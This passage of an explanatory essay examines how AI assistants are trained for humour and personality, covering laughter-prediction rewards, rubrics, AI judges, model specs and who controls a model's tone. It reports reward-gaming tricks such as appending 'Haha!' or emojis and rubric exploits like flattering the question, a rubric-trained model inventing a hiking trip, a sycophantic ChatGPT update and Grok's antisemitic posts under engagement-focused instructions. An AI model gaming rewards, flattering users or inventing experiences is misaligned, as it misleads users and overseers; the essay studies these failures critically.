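Here L is the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of laughter, and any negative result counts as 0. Certain laughter scores 1, and a probability of one in 100 million scores 0. In an early test, the average L was about −14.3, a probability below one in a million. The reward therefore mostly compared replies that the audience model rated very unlikely to get a laugh. This isn't necessarily a fault, since most remarks about spreadsheets don't get a laugh, but it left a lot of room to raise the score with tricks that didn't make a reply funnier.

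### Fake laughter and shuffled words

Larson tried out tricks on the scoring system to find flaws that a model in training could exploit. The trained model did not discover these tricks.

Suppose the partner complains that the spreadsheet has crashed again, and the model replies, "At least one of us gets to go home early." The simplest trick for raising the predicted probability of laughter is to add "Haha!" to the end of the reply. Across 500 conversations, this typically multiplied the probability by nearly 600. A laughing emoji multiplied it by about 300, while "Okay." made almost no difference. The audience model had presumably learned that laughter tends to be followed by more laughter, whoever laughs first.

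Larson dealt with this by deleting laughter only from the copy of the conversation that the audience model read. The model being trained could still laugh in its replies, but common forms such as "lol" and "hahaha" no longer gave it an advantage. The filter's list omitted "xD" and three emojis, each of which still multiplied the probability by between about 80 and 270. The trained model hardly ever used them, although a longer training run might have changed that.

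A less obvious problem was that the model's next reply scored about 0.10 higher for taste if the partner had just laughed, even if nothing in the reply was funny. Of the predictors measured, how much the partner laughed best predicted which training conversations scored well. The solution was to delete both speakers' laughter. This loses little, because the remark that made the partner laugh already has its own score.

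Larson had also tried to reward surprise directly, on the theory that a joke should be unexpected but still make sense. A program predicted an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist, then compared both with the real reply using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The real reply passed if it was far from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with a twist.

This test let through 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words were in random order. "Home us at early gets of least go one to" would have had about as good a chance of passing as the joke about going home early. Adding a check for fluent language caught all the scrambled replies, but the combined test also rejected some witty ones and failed other checks, and Larson never used it in training. Blocking nonsense is harder when the jokes have to be kept, because jokes are often odd sentences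 too.

### What the model learned

The model went through three rounds of training. In the last two, taste had three times the weight of staying on topic or avoiding repetition. In 1,000 new conversations, the final version had an average combined score of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the original.

Most of this improvement had little to do with humour. A single forbidden character or stage direction gave a whole conversation a score of zero, and the number of zeros fell from 184 to 110. By a rough calculation, that drop accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. Much of the rest came from the model staying on topic and repeating itself less.

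Taste rose by 0.009, short of the target of 0.015 that Larson set in advance. Two repeat tests gave gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086. A gain of 0.009 means the predicted probability of laughter rose by roughly a fifth, which is tiny compared with the effect of typing "Haha!".

One likely reason is that the signal was noisy. When 200 requests reached the audience model at once, its values of L for the same reply typically varied by 1.4 to 1.7, while training had raised the average by about 0.17. The training system sent only 24 requests at a time, so its scores may have been steadier. Measurable features of the model's own replies also explained only about 1% of the differences in taste between comparable conversations. Wit, which is hard to measure, may have explained more, but the reward clearly depended on a lot that the model couldn't control.

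Larson doesn't conclude that conversational humour is impossible to learn, and a better signal might work. Whether the trained model is funnier is also unknown, because the experiment didn't include a human comparison with the original.

### Why captions did not help

Larson trained a scorer called Jestimator on people's ratings from the *New Yorker* contest instead of an AI audience's predictions. Given a caption and a description of the cartoon, Jestimator predicted how highly people had ranked the caption among the entries for that cartoon. It learned to rank captions in contests that were not in its training data.

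It did not work on conversations. When given replies along with the partner's preceding messages, it tended to choose the ones that the audience model rated less likely to get a laugh. This doesn't show which of the two was wrong, since people hadn't validated the audience model either. When Larson reviewed replies personally, the audience model's choices did better. That is weak evidence, because it comes from one person judging repetitive office talk, and the analysis left out pairs in which neither reply was funny.

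There are good reasons to expect the scorer to fail. A caption has to be funny beside a drawing that every rater can see, while a reply may be funny only because of something the partner said earlier. "At least one of us gets to go home early" is a decent answer to a colleague whose spreadsheet has crashed, but would probably do badly in a caption contest. The scorer was also trained almost entirely on attempts at humour, so it could learn which attempts people preferred, but not that a plain answer is sometimes better than any joke. Even among standalone jokes, the formula that Tikhonov and Ivanov fitted to Reddit votes did no better than guessing for other audiences.

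A more suitable dataset would contain replies from real conversations, judged by the people taking part, who could also say when they didn't want a joke. Building it would cost more than collecting votes on captions, because each reply makes sense only in its own conversation and few people can judge it.

### "We've solved it"

Some people at Anthropic apparently believed they had got much further. Jacob Coxon, who worked there for four months according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), told *New York Magazine* about an internal chat channel with a version of Claude trained to "solve humor". Landymore's *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor* (2026) quotes Coxon's recollection that colleagues announced, "Yeah, we solved humor," and he replied, "You clearly haven't solved humor."

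This is one former employee's memory, and it doesn't include how Anthropic trained or tested the model. The colleagues may also have been joking. If they meant that Claude could pick jokes a known group of readers would like, they were exaggerating something researchers can partly do, as the 77% accuracy on Humor Arena shows. If they meant that it was funny in conversation, they would have needed evidence that people who talk to the model find it funnier, which Larson's experiment didn't provide.

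They could also have judged their own taste correctly. People who share an office and a chat channel know many of the same references, so a model trained on their favourite jokes might amuse them but baffle a new colleague.

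## Can a written description and an AI judge replace human labellers?

A developer who can't find labellers with the right sense of humour can instead describe what the assistant should be like and have a language model use that description to compare answers. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers using a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic first used a version of the method to shape a model's personality in Claude 3.

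*Claude's Character* (2024) describes how Anthropic staff listed traits in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude wrote user messages relevant to each trait, wrote several answers to each message guided by the traits, and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic then trained a preference model (also called a reward model) on the rankings.

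No labeller took part in the ranking, but researchers still set the standard: they wrote the traits and closely checked how each one changed Claude's behaviour. Claude took over what Coyne calls the extension role, in which a labeller judges answers as the designers would. Anthropic counted "witty conversationalists" among the people worth admiring, but none of the traits it quoted mentions wit, so outsiders can't tell which jokes, if any, Claude ranked highly.

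### Training a humorous persona in the open

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first version of this method that anyone can inspect and run. They wrote constitutions of about ten statements each for 11 personas, including humorous, sarcastic and loving ones, and trained each persona into three small models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3). The humorous constitution describes an assistant that teases gently, jokes about its own imperfections and finds "thoughtful ways to introduce levity" even when the subject is serious.

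Suppose a user asks for a note reminding their flatmates to do the washing-up. In the first stage of training, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the humorous constitution and writes a note in character. The small model writes a note without seeing the constitution. Direct preference optimisation then makes the first note more probable and the second less probable. No person or AI judge compares the two notes. The first counts as the preferred one because the larger model wrote it, even if its joke is bad.

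In the second stage, the small model produces text about itself. It writes 10,000 answers to ten requests, such as for a biography or a letter to an older version of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on these 12,000 transcripts, which add details to its character that the designers didn't write into the constitution. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

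To measure the change, the researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had picked. The model answered an ordinary user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer displayed. The researchers used 25,000 of these verdicts to calculate Elo ratings for about 150 traits. They call the ratings revealed preferences because they reflect what a model does rather than how it describes itself. Before training, the three models' trait rankings were rather different, with an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87.

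The personas also tended to persist. In one test, the original model gave a bland first answer and the trained model continued the conversation. A program trained to recognise the 11 personas scored 0.95 out of 1 on the trained Llama's replies, compared with 0.79 for a Llama that had been through only the first stage.

These tests show that a page of text can produce a stable and recognisable personality, but not that anyone would enjoy it. A program can recognise a humorous persona even when its puns are bad. The paper's example from the humorous Llama is a haiku comparing its thoughts to popcorn, whereas the original model wrote about snow and moonlight. The new poem is livelier but not very funny. GLM 4.5 Air also served as both teacher and judge, which Maiya and colleagues acknowledge may have made their evaluation circular. They recommend adding human raters.

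The researchers then used five standard tests to check whether the training had made the models less capable. They concluded that it had little or no effect, except on a persona they had deliberately trained to give misleading advice. The table gives percentage scores for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the average across all five tests.

| Model and test | Original | Loving | Flourishing (candid and ethical) |
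|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 45.4 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1, average | 61.2 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, average | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 46.6 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3, average | 55.0 | 56.6 | 56.0 |

The averages mostly support the researchers' conclusion, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell by about 7 points with both personas. The standard error of each score is only 1.2 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen's average still rose because it gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. For a company whose assistant answers factual questions, that gain doesn't make up for the loss. The researchers did not report these tests for the humorous or sarcastic personas, so we can't tell from the results whether training a model to joke makes it less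 accurate.

### Rewarding a tone with a rubric

A constitution describes a whole character, whereas a rubric lists separate criteria for scoring one answer. According to Lambert, rubrics became common in training in late 2024 and 2025, because they gave developers something close to a checkable standard for requests that have no checkable answer. An AI judge scores the answer on each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual way to combine the scores:

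reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here s₁ is the score for the first criterion, w₁ is the weight the developer gives it, and k is the number of criteria.

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used a rubric called "Plain Narrative" to make a model sound less preachy and less like a machine. An AI judge scored the model's writing from 1 to 5 on each criterion and gave a reason for each score.

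| Criterion | What the judge should look for |
|---|---|
| Voice and tone | Calm acceptance of life and death, concrete physical details, restrained emotion |
| Content and ideas | Insights that arise from experience instead of a lecture, respect for ordinary life |
| Language and style | Short, plain sentences, specific sensory details, a natural rhythm without too much polish |

Suppose a developer scores answers on three criteria, giving half the weight to voice and a quarter to each of the other two. An answer that scores 4 for voice, 2 for content and 4 for the third criterion earns 3.5 overall, so a good voice can make up for thin content. Huang and colleagues sometimes prevented this with a veto, which cancels the whole reward if an answer fails one essential criterion.

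The researchers wrote or generated more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on just over 5,000 examples. Its average score on seven tests of writing, emotional understanding and instruction-following rose from 65.3 to 70.5, beating the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Its scores on two writing tests rose by 4.1 and 4.5 points. The biggest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing, so the average overstates how much the model's own writing improved. The researchers also collected human ratings, and report that standard tests did not consistently reflect them.

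Training on rubrics for one quality could lower scores for another. Training only for creativity and empathy lowered scores on two tests of following instructions by about 6 points, and training only on instructions lowered a score for emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. The researchers reduced this conflict by training the model in two stages, first on following instructions and then on creativity. The final model's average on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, though its score on a coding test fell by 4.3 points.

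A more serious problem in the paper's own showcase is that a trained model made up a personal experience. Asked "When in your life have you felt the most alive?", the original Qwen3 replied that it had no such moments and invited the user to share one. The model trained for plain narrative described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. Anthropic's 2022 instructions told workers to mark down a similar answer, in which the assistant invented a son called Cody. The Plain Narrative rubric has criteria for lived experience and physical detail but none for honesty.

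The answer wasn't plain either. It called the narrator's body "a symphony of ache" and had the mountain reply to the climber. A person reading the rubric would surely have penalised this, so either the judge applied the rubric differently or the training only partly worked.

People can supply criteria that a designer forgets. *GrowLoop* (2026) lists eight criteria that a program extracted from human-labelled examples. One is that the answer validates feelings "without being overly cutesy or performative". Another is that it "does not invent fake autobiographical stories", which would have ruled out the trek. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), rubrics that a model wrote with access to a reference answer matched human preferences better than rubrics written without one. That experiment used medical questions, and experts can agree on a good answer to those more easily than comedians could agree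 on a reference joke.

Models also learn to satisfy a rubric without doing what its writer wanted. Huang and colleagues found that their model quickly learned to score highly without improving, so they gave no reward to any answer that opened by praising the question or that praised itself. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that keeps revising its rubrics during training to catch such tricks. Its sample entry for "wit" describes the criterion as "prone to sarcasm hacks", meaning that a model can earn the points by being snide. *Writer-R1* (2026) instead shows the rubric to the model before it writes. This makes the requirements clear, but a model told that a joke needs a twist can still add one that isn't funny.

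### How often AI judges agree with people

Both methods depend on an AI judge that can recognise the quality it is scoring. Judges are good at spotting mistakes, which can make them look better at judging taste than they are. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from researchers at ByteDance and elsewhere, aimed to remove this advantage. The researchers collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, and tried to match each pair for correctness and length. Trained labellers had preferred one text in each pair for its creativity, style or emotional force.

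Fourteen AI judges, including versions of Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, picked the labellers' favourite 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Four standard reward models averaged 52.7%. Two of those four have almost identical English scores in every genre, which looks like a copying error, but correcting it probably wouldn't raise the average much.

One reward model, which wrote out its reasoning before choosing, did much better, matching the labellers on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones. On funny writing, it scored 72.9% and 67.9%. The paper's summary gives 81.8% as the result for the whole approach, but two similar models that also reasoned first scored between 50% and 63%. The AI judges that reasoned also did no better than those that didn't, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the higher score.

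A judge with good taste could still score low by disagreeing with these labellers, who had eight hours of training in applying one rubric. Trained writers and general readers can prefer opposite passages, so the judge might have agreed with a different group. People aren't very consistent either. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students rate answers one at a time and then choose between the same answers in pairs. A student's ratings and choices agreed only 60% of the time, counting ties as a separate result.

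Still, AI judges' scores for some qualities bear almost no relation to people's. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and an AI judge scored human-written stories on 11 subjective qualities. The rank correlation between their scores exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration, which is closely tied to a story's length and amount of detail. The correlation for surprise was 0.01, which is a problem for judging humour because many jokes depend on surprise.

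Changing one word in the question can also change an AI judge's preferences. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports that a judge's overall preferences shifted when it was asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional". A reliable judge would have reversed its answers. In a separate test, a plot counted as creative only if the judge rated it at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of the 150 creative plots and none of the 150 uncreative ones met this standard. A model trained with such a strict reward would have almost nothing to learn from.

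### Favouring length and AI writing

Some errors would steer training in a predictable direction. If a judge tracks length more reliably than surprise, a model trained on its scores can raise them most easily by writing more. The two rambling jokes that shared the top score in an early *HumorRank* test fit this pattern. But whether longer answers are worse depends on what readers want. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI judges by researchers at Meta and several universities, wordier answers tended to win in one public dataset and lose in another.

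AI judges also tend to rate AI writing highly. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compared human and AI answers in Oogiri, the Japanese comedy game. People placed the AI answers below the middle tier of human ones, while AI judges rated them level with the best human answers or higher. The judges also gave high marks to irrelevant answers that people found unfunny, so they may overrate AI jokes partly because they don't detect what makes an answer fail, and not only because they favour prose like their own. Either way, training with such a judge would reward a model for jokes that people don't enjoy.

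### Same observations, different winners

Cao and colleagues found that AI judges often disagree about which of two answers is better even when they agree about the answers' attributes. They gave 21 AI judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asked which answer was better overall, then which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. On the pairs that divided the judges, two judges picked the same winner 49.8% of the time but agreed about the attributes 84.3% of the time. Seven people who judged 21 disputed cases also agreed less about the winner (57.6%) than about the attributes (92.8%).

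In one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split eight to eleven over which was better. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful, so they disagreed about how much each quality mattered.

The researchers estimated these weights for each judge. Suppose one washing-up note is wittier and the other is clearer. Judge A gives wit a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1, so the witty note leads by 1 and wins about 73% of the time, using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. Judge B reverses the weights, so the witty note wins only about 27% of the time, even though both judges may agree about which note is wittier.

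Each judge's weights were stable, but they differed between judges, even those from the same developer. Google's Gemma 4 gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while an older Gemma 3 model gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A company that upgrades its judge could therefore change its assistant's personality without changing the description.

The high agreement about attributes has limits. The researchers counted a judge's verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers, which removed many uncertain cases. Agreement was also lower on some attributes that mattered a lot to the final choice. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

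A rubric mostly lists what a judge should consider, not how much weight to give each quality. For example, a developer who writes "be witty but clear" has named two qualities without saying which should take priority. Cao and colleagues compared two ways of using the same six attributes. One listed them in a rubric, and the other took the judge's verdict on each attribute and calculated the best weights from labelled examples. Calculating the weights worked better for three of four judges and about equally well for the fourth. With one small judge, the rubric improved the choices but moved the weights further from the target.

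The calculated weights for all 87 attributes raised the judges' average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. The gain was 4.0 points when one dataset with obvious differences in style was excluded. Four judges tested with just 256 labelled pairs from each dataset gained between 1.7 and 4.1 points. Some of the reference labels came from AI, but a developer who wanted to match the taste of real users would need labels from people.

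### Old tastes in a new judge

Critics of AI judges argue that the written description only appears to replace the labellers. Developers first train most judges on human preferences. If those preferences came from people who pictured a polite customer assistant, the judge may accept a single harmless pun as "playful banter". The labellers' taste would then pass into the new model, although nobody could identify the labellers or ask them what they meant.

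The stable weights that Cao and colleagues found are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. The study did not trace the weights to any judge's training data, and they could also come from a judge's pretraining or from the developer's own rules.

Replacing many people with one judge also removes variety, including the disagreements that show tastes differ. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that AI labellers agreed with one another more than people did, and warned that this may reflect shared bias. The AI labels correlated only moderately with people's preferences. If five AI judges agree that a joke is funny, a developer might take that as strong evidence, but the judges may share the same blind spots.

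### A standard that critics can read

The best reply is that people can read and criticise a written standard, which they can't do with the sense of humour of 40 contractors. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude's character, and says Anthropic publishes its intentions for transparency. The company can also update the text, as it did in January 2026. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that Anthropic consulted outside experts in areas where AI carries more risk.

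A written description is also cheaper to revise than a set of human labels. Maiya and colleagues' description of a humorous assistant calls for levity on serious topics, so the assistant might joke with someone planning a funeral. If critics objected, the researchers could add an exception and train the model again, much as they refined their constitutions after testing early models. A developer with human labellers would have to rewrite the instructions and pay for new comparisons.

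But a critic who reads only the constitution can't see how the judge weighs one sentence against another. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the text. A developer could make its standard much easier to check by also publishing sample pairs with the judge's verdicts, including hard cases such as a joke that is funny but slightly unkind.

The developer could then show a few hundred of the same pairs to the people who will use the assistant, which is far less work than collecting the tens of thousands of comparisons that a reward model needs. If most flatmates dislike the washing-up notes that the judge ranks first, the developer can rewrite the description and run the judge again. If the rankings hardly change, the problem is probably the judge.

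## Who decides what personality a model should have?

Suppose a flour company offers customers a baking assistant built on another firm's language model. A customer writes, "My sourdough came out flat again." The assistant could explain how to revive a weak starter, or it could first joke that the customer has baked a cracker. Whether it makes the joke depends on the rules the model's developer wrote, the flour company's instructions and anything the customer has asked for. It also depends on labellers and AI judges, who have no formal say but whose choices taught the model when people prefer a joke to a plain answer.

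### Humour at the bottom of the list

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which accompanied the first draft of the company's model specification, already counted tone and personality as part of how a model behaves. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranked instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own firm rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines came last, and even a hint from the context could override them. For example, a user who asked for a realistic pirate had implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

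OpenAI treated humour as a guideline, so the flour company could ban jokes outright, and if it didn't, a customer could ask for them or forbid them. "Light-hearted humor is encouraged in appropriate contexts", OpenAI wrote, but a model helping with a task should put efficiency and directness first. When neither the company nor the customer had stated a preference, the model had to infer whether a complaint about flat bread was small talk or a request for help.

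OpenAI's examples show how narrow the permission was. In one, a user says they feel sad and asks how the assistant is. In one reply, it says it feels the same because cosmic rays have been flipping its bits. OpenAI marked this reply as a violation for pretending to have feelings, although few readers would have taken the cosmic rays literally. Like Anthropic's 2022 rule about the invented son Cody, this judgement discourages absurd jokes that deceive nobody.

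OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summed up that version's default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". By October, OpenAI (2025) had expanded the guidance on manner, with headings such as "Love humanity", "Be rationally optimistic" and "Be curious". These instructions ranked above guidelines, so only an explicit instruction could override them. The model was to sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend" and choose facts and anecdotes that made an answer enjoyable, though the passage on being interesting didn't mention jokes.

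The October examples were detailed enough for a labeller to use. In one, a user asks how two apps agree on a secret key, and three answers give much the same facts. OpenAI approved the first, which calls the method clever and asks a friendly question. It rejected the second as dry, and the third as performative for describing the mathematics as an "intricate mathematical dance".

Some of this guidance went beyond style. In the section "Use appropriate style", the passage on optimism said that progress and technology "have consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth". This is a view of history, and one that suits a technology company's interests. The February version had no such sentence.

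### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. Some stronger defaults remain, such as approaching questions objectively. The model may argue for one side if someone asks, but not merely because it guesses that the user would like to hear it.

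A model that adapts to people's preferences has to learn what they are, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the new rules for this in OpenAI's Model Spec. The model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. It must never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority. So if the flour company has banned jokes, the assistant can't make one just because it remembers that this customer likes puns.

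The rule about one-off requests addresses the hasty inferences that Zhang, Liu and August found in models. Another rule covers where a model may repeat what a user has told it. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. Under the same principle, the model would leave her private joke about her manager out of a status report.

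OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This is a reasonable argument for dropping detailed rules about style, because nobody could list which jokes suit every user. But the assistant still has to answer a new customer in some tone, with no history to adapt to. OpenAI has retired much of its written description of the default personality, though the default remains in the trained model. Critics who could once object to a particular example in the Spec will now more often have to test the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec anyway.

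Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes a different objection. OpenAI removed the headings "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and Mowshowitz would have preferred to see them given more authority: "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." The objection is convincing for love of humanity, which could affect what a model does as well as how it talks. It is less convincing for much of the other material, since whether an explanation of encryption sounds too dry is a question of style. The new value of care also keeps some of the substance, because it includes attention to the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect.

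### Anthropic's account of a character

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. In the January 2026 text of the constitution, Anthropic hopes Claude will have traits such as curiosity, calm, warmth and directness. It also wants Claude, where appropriate, "to have fun, to play, to be creative".

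Anthropic's standard for humour is even looser than OpenAI's old guideline. It presents play as part of a healthy character, without explaining what makes a joke good or which occasions suit one. But Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging, so a joke designed to keep someone chatting longer would fail that test even if it were funny.

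The constitution still lets businesses give Claude a persona with a different name and personality, and lets users ask for crude language or harsh feedback. Anthropic compares Claude to a good actor, who can play many parts while keeping the same underlying values. The flour company could turn Claude into a grumpy baker called Bertha, but it could not use that persona to lie to customers in ways that harm them.

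### The people who write the rules

Few people write these documents. At Anthropic, Amanda Askell leads the work on Claude's character and is the constitution's main author, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. At OpenAI, Joanne Jang founded the Model Behavior team, which worked on the personality of the company's models. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that the team had about 14 members and that OpenAI was merging it into its larger post-training group. Jang moved to a new project. OpenAI presumably hoped to bring decisions about personality closer to the people who train the models, but the change also made it harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible for them.

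More companies are now writing such documents. Microsoft published its own in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI has placed the Model Spec in the public domain, so a company with no character team can copy it. A few people's idea of good manners could therefore spread to models they never worked on.

### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, has had an unusually visible influence on its chatbot's personality. When the company introduced Grok in November 2023, it advertised a chatbot with "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", and advised people who hated humour not to use it. Musk had already complained publicly that other companies were training their models to be "woke".

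In February 2025, Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and interviews with xAI's tutors, that the company had told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. One worker thought they were training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". It isn't clear from the documents alone how much Grok changed as a result, but the instructions closely match Musk's public complaints.

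These instructions mixed humour with politics. A tutor who has to mark down "woke" answers may well reward a joke for mocking an approved target, whether or not it is funny. Users who wanted the advertised wit would then also get the owner's politics.

Owners can also change a model's manner without labellers, by editing the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. Some of these told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritise being engaging over its other values. All three were about tone, so a company can't safely leave tone to whoever happens to edit the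 prompt.

### Businesses, users and settings

The table sets out who controls what under OpenAI's arrangements. Anthropic's are similar.

| Party | What it controls | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Spec, the firm limits and the trained default | Customers can leave, and governments can intervene |
| A business, such as the flour company | The tone of its own product | OpenAI's firm limits |
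| A user | The tone of their own conversations | The business's instructions and OpenAI's firm limits |
| Labellers and AI judges | Which answer counts as better when the rules are vague | OpenAI decides what to ask them and which labels to keep |
| People OpenAI consults | Nothing directly | OpenAI chooses the questions and decides what to adopt |

In 2025, OpenAI justified giving businesses so much control by arguing that those with overly restrictive rules would lose customers to competitors. That seems right for a shop with an irritating assistant, but the argument is weaker for a government office or an employer's internal helpdesk, whose users can't switch to another provider.

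People who use ChatGPT directly have more choice. OpenAI offered four preset personalities, including Cynic and Nerd, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and later added more. *ChatGPT Personality Settings* (Life Happens!, 2026) lists controls for tone, warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and structure. ChatGPT has no separate control for humour, so someone who wants dry jokes has to pick the nearest preset or describe their taste in writing.

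Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, says the five settings have been available since December 2025 and that most people have never opened them. If that is right, the default personality matters far more than the settings, because someone who doesn't know they exist has hardly chosen ChatGPT's enthusiasm.

### When users protest

Users have also, by complaining, got companies to make personality changes that they could not make themselves through settings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, after complaints. A larger protest followed in August, when the company launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o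 back for paying subscribers. A week later, the company made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question".

This was a lot of influence for people with no formal power, but it is hard to know how many users they spoke for. People who are attached to a model's personality have a strong reason to protest when it changes, while those who prefer the new one have little reason to write in. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure is also a poor measure of taste, since most people used the free version and couldn't choose GPT-4o.

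A company that changes a model's personality in response to complaints may then hear from users who want the opposite. Some users asked for more warmth in August 2025, and by October 2026 Komando was explaining how to make ChatGPT less of a cheerleader. If both groups are right about what they enjoy, no single default will satisfy them.

### Asking the public

Two developers have tried to consult people more systematically. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used Polis, a website where they could propose rules and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

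The researchers kept statements that had support across the main opinion groups, turned them into principles and trained a small model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution at the time. The resulting model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's version and showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

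Two years later, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how AI should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, according to *Collective alignment* (2025). Participants ranked possible answers to contentious prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then looked for places where the rankings conflicted with the Spec and changed the text in some of them but not others.

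Both exercises gathered what Coyne would call evidence, because neither company promised to follow the result. They also dealt mainly with values and controversial subjects, so they provide little guidance on jokes.

Anthropic's method, which required support from every group, would be awkward for humour. That requirement is sensible for a rule that will apply to everyone, such as treating disabled people with respect. But it would exclude any joke that half the participants loved and the other half hated, leaving mostly inoffensive jokes that probably few people would love.

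### Company, user or public?

The case for leaving personality to the company is mainly practical. The customer who complains about flat bread has expressed no preference about the assistant's personality, so somebody has to decide how it will answer. A small team can create a coherent character, notice when a joke goes wrong and correct it within days. Coyne's arguments from property rights and clear responsibility also support leaving the decision to the company. But Grok shows the risk when an owner has strong opinions about more than style. Users who find a chatbot rude can switch to another, but they may never notice that its jokes target only one political side.

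Letting users choose a model's personality avoids imposing one taste on everybody. The customer knows better than OpenAI or the flour company whether a joke about the bread would be welcome. In the houseplant example, giving each group its usual favourite satisfied far more users than pooling everyone's preferences did. But if most users never open the settings, the company still decides for them, and it also decides which options to offer.

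Public input could improve the default for those people. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". A representative group can also speak for people who would never join a protest. The main objection is that the company chooses the questions and keeps the right to ignore the answers, so a consultation can lend a decision legitimacy without changing it. A company could answer much of this objection by publishing the results and explaining each proposal it rejects.

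Public input seems better suited to setting limits than to choosing jokes. A public panel could reasonably decide whether a baking assistant may tease customers about their weight, but it would be slow and unreliable at judging whether a particular joke is funny. The company can settle that by trying the joke on some customers and letting the rest switch it off.

### Who fills the gaps

Even a company with full formal control depends on other people to apply its guidelines. "Light-hearted humor is encouraged in appropriate contexts" leaves open whether a failed loaf is an appropriate context. If OpenAI asks labellers to compare a plain answer with the cracker joke, the labellers have to decide that themselves. One may think the customer sounds fed up and wants help, while another may read "again" as an invitation to laugh. After training on thousands of such comparisons, the model follows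 a much more specific pattern of when to joke than the Spec sets out.

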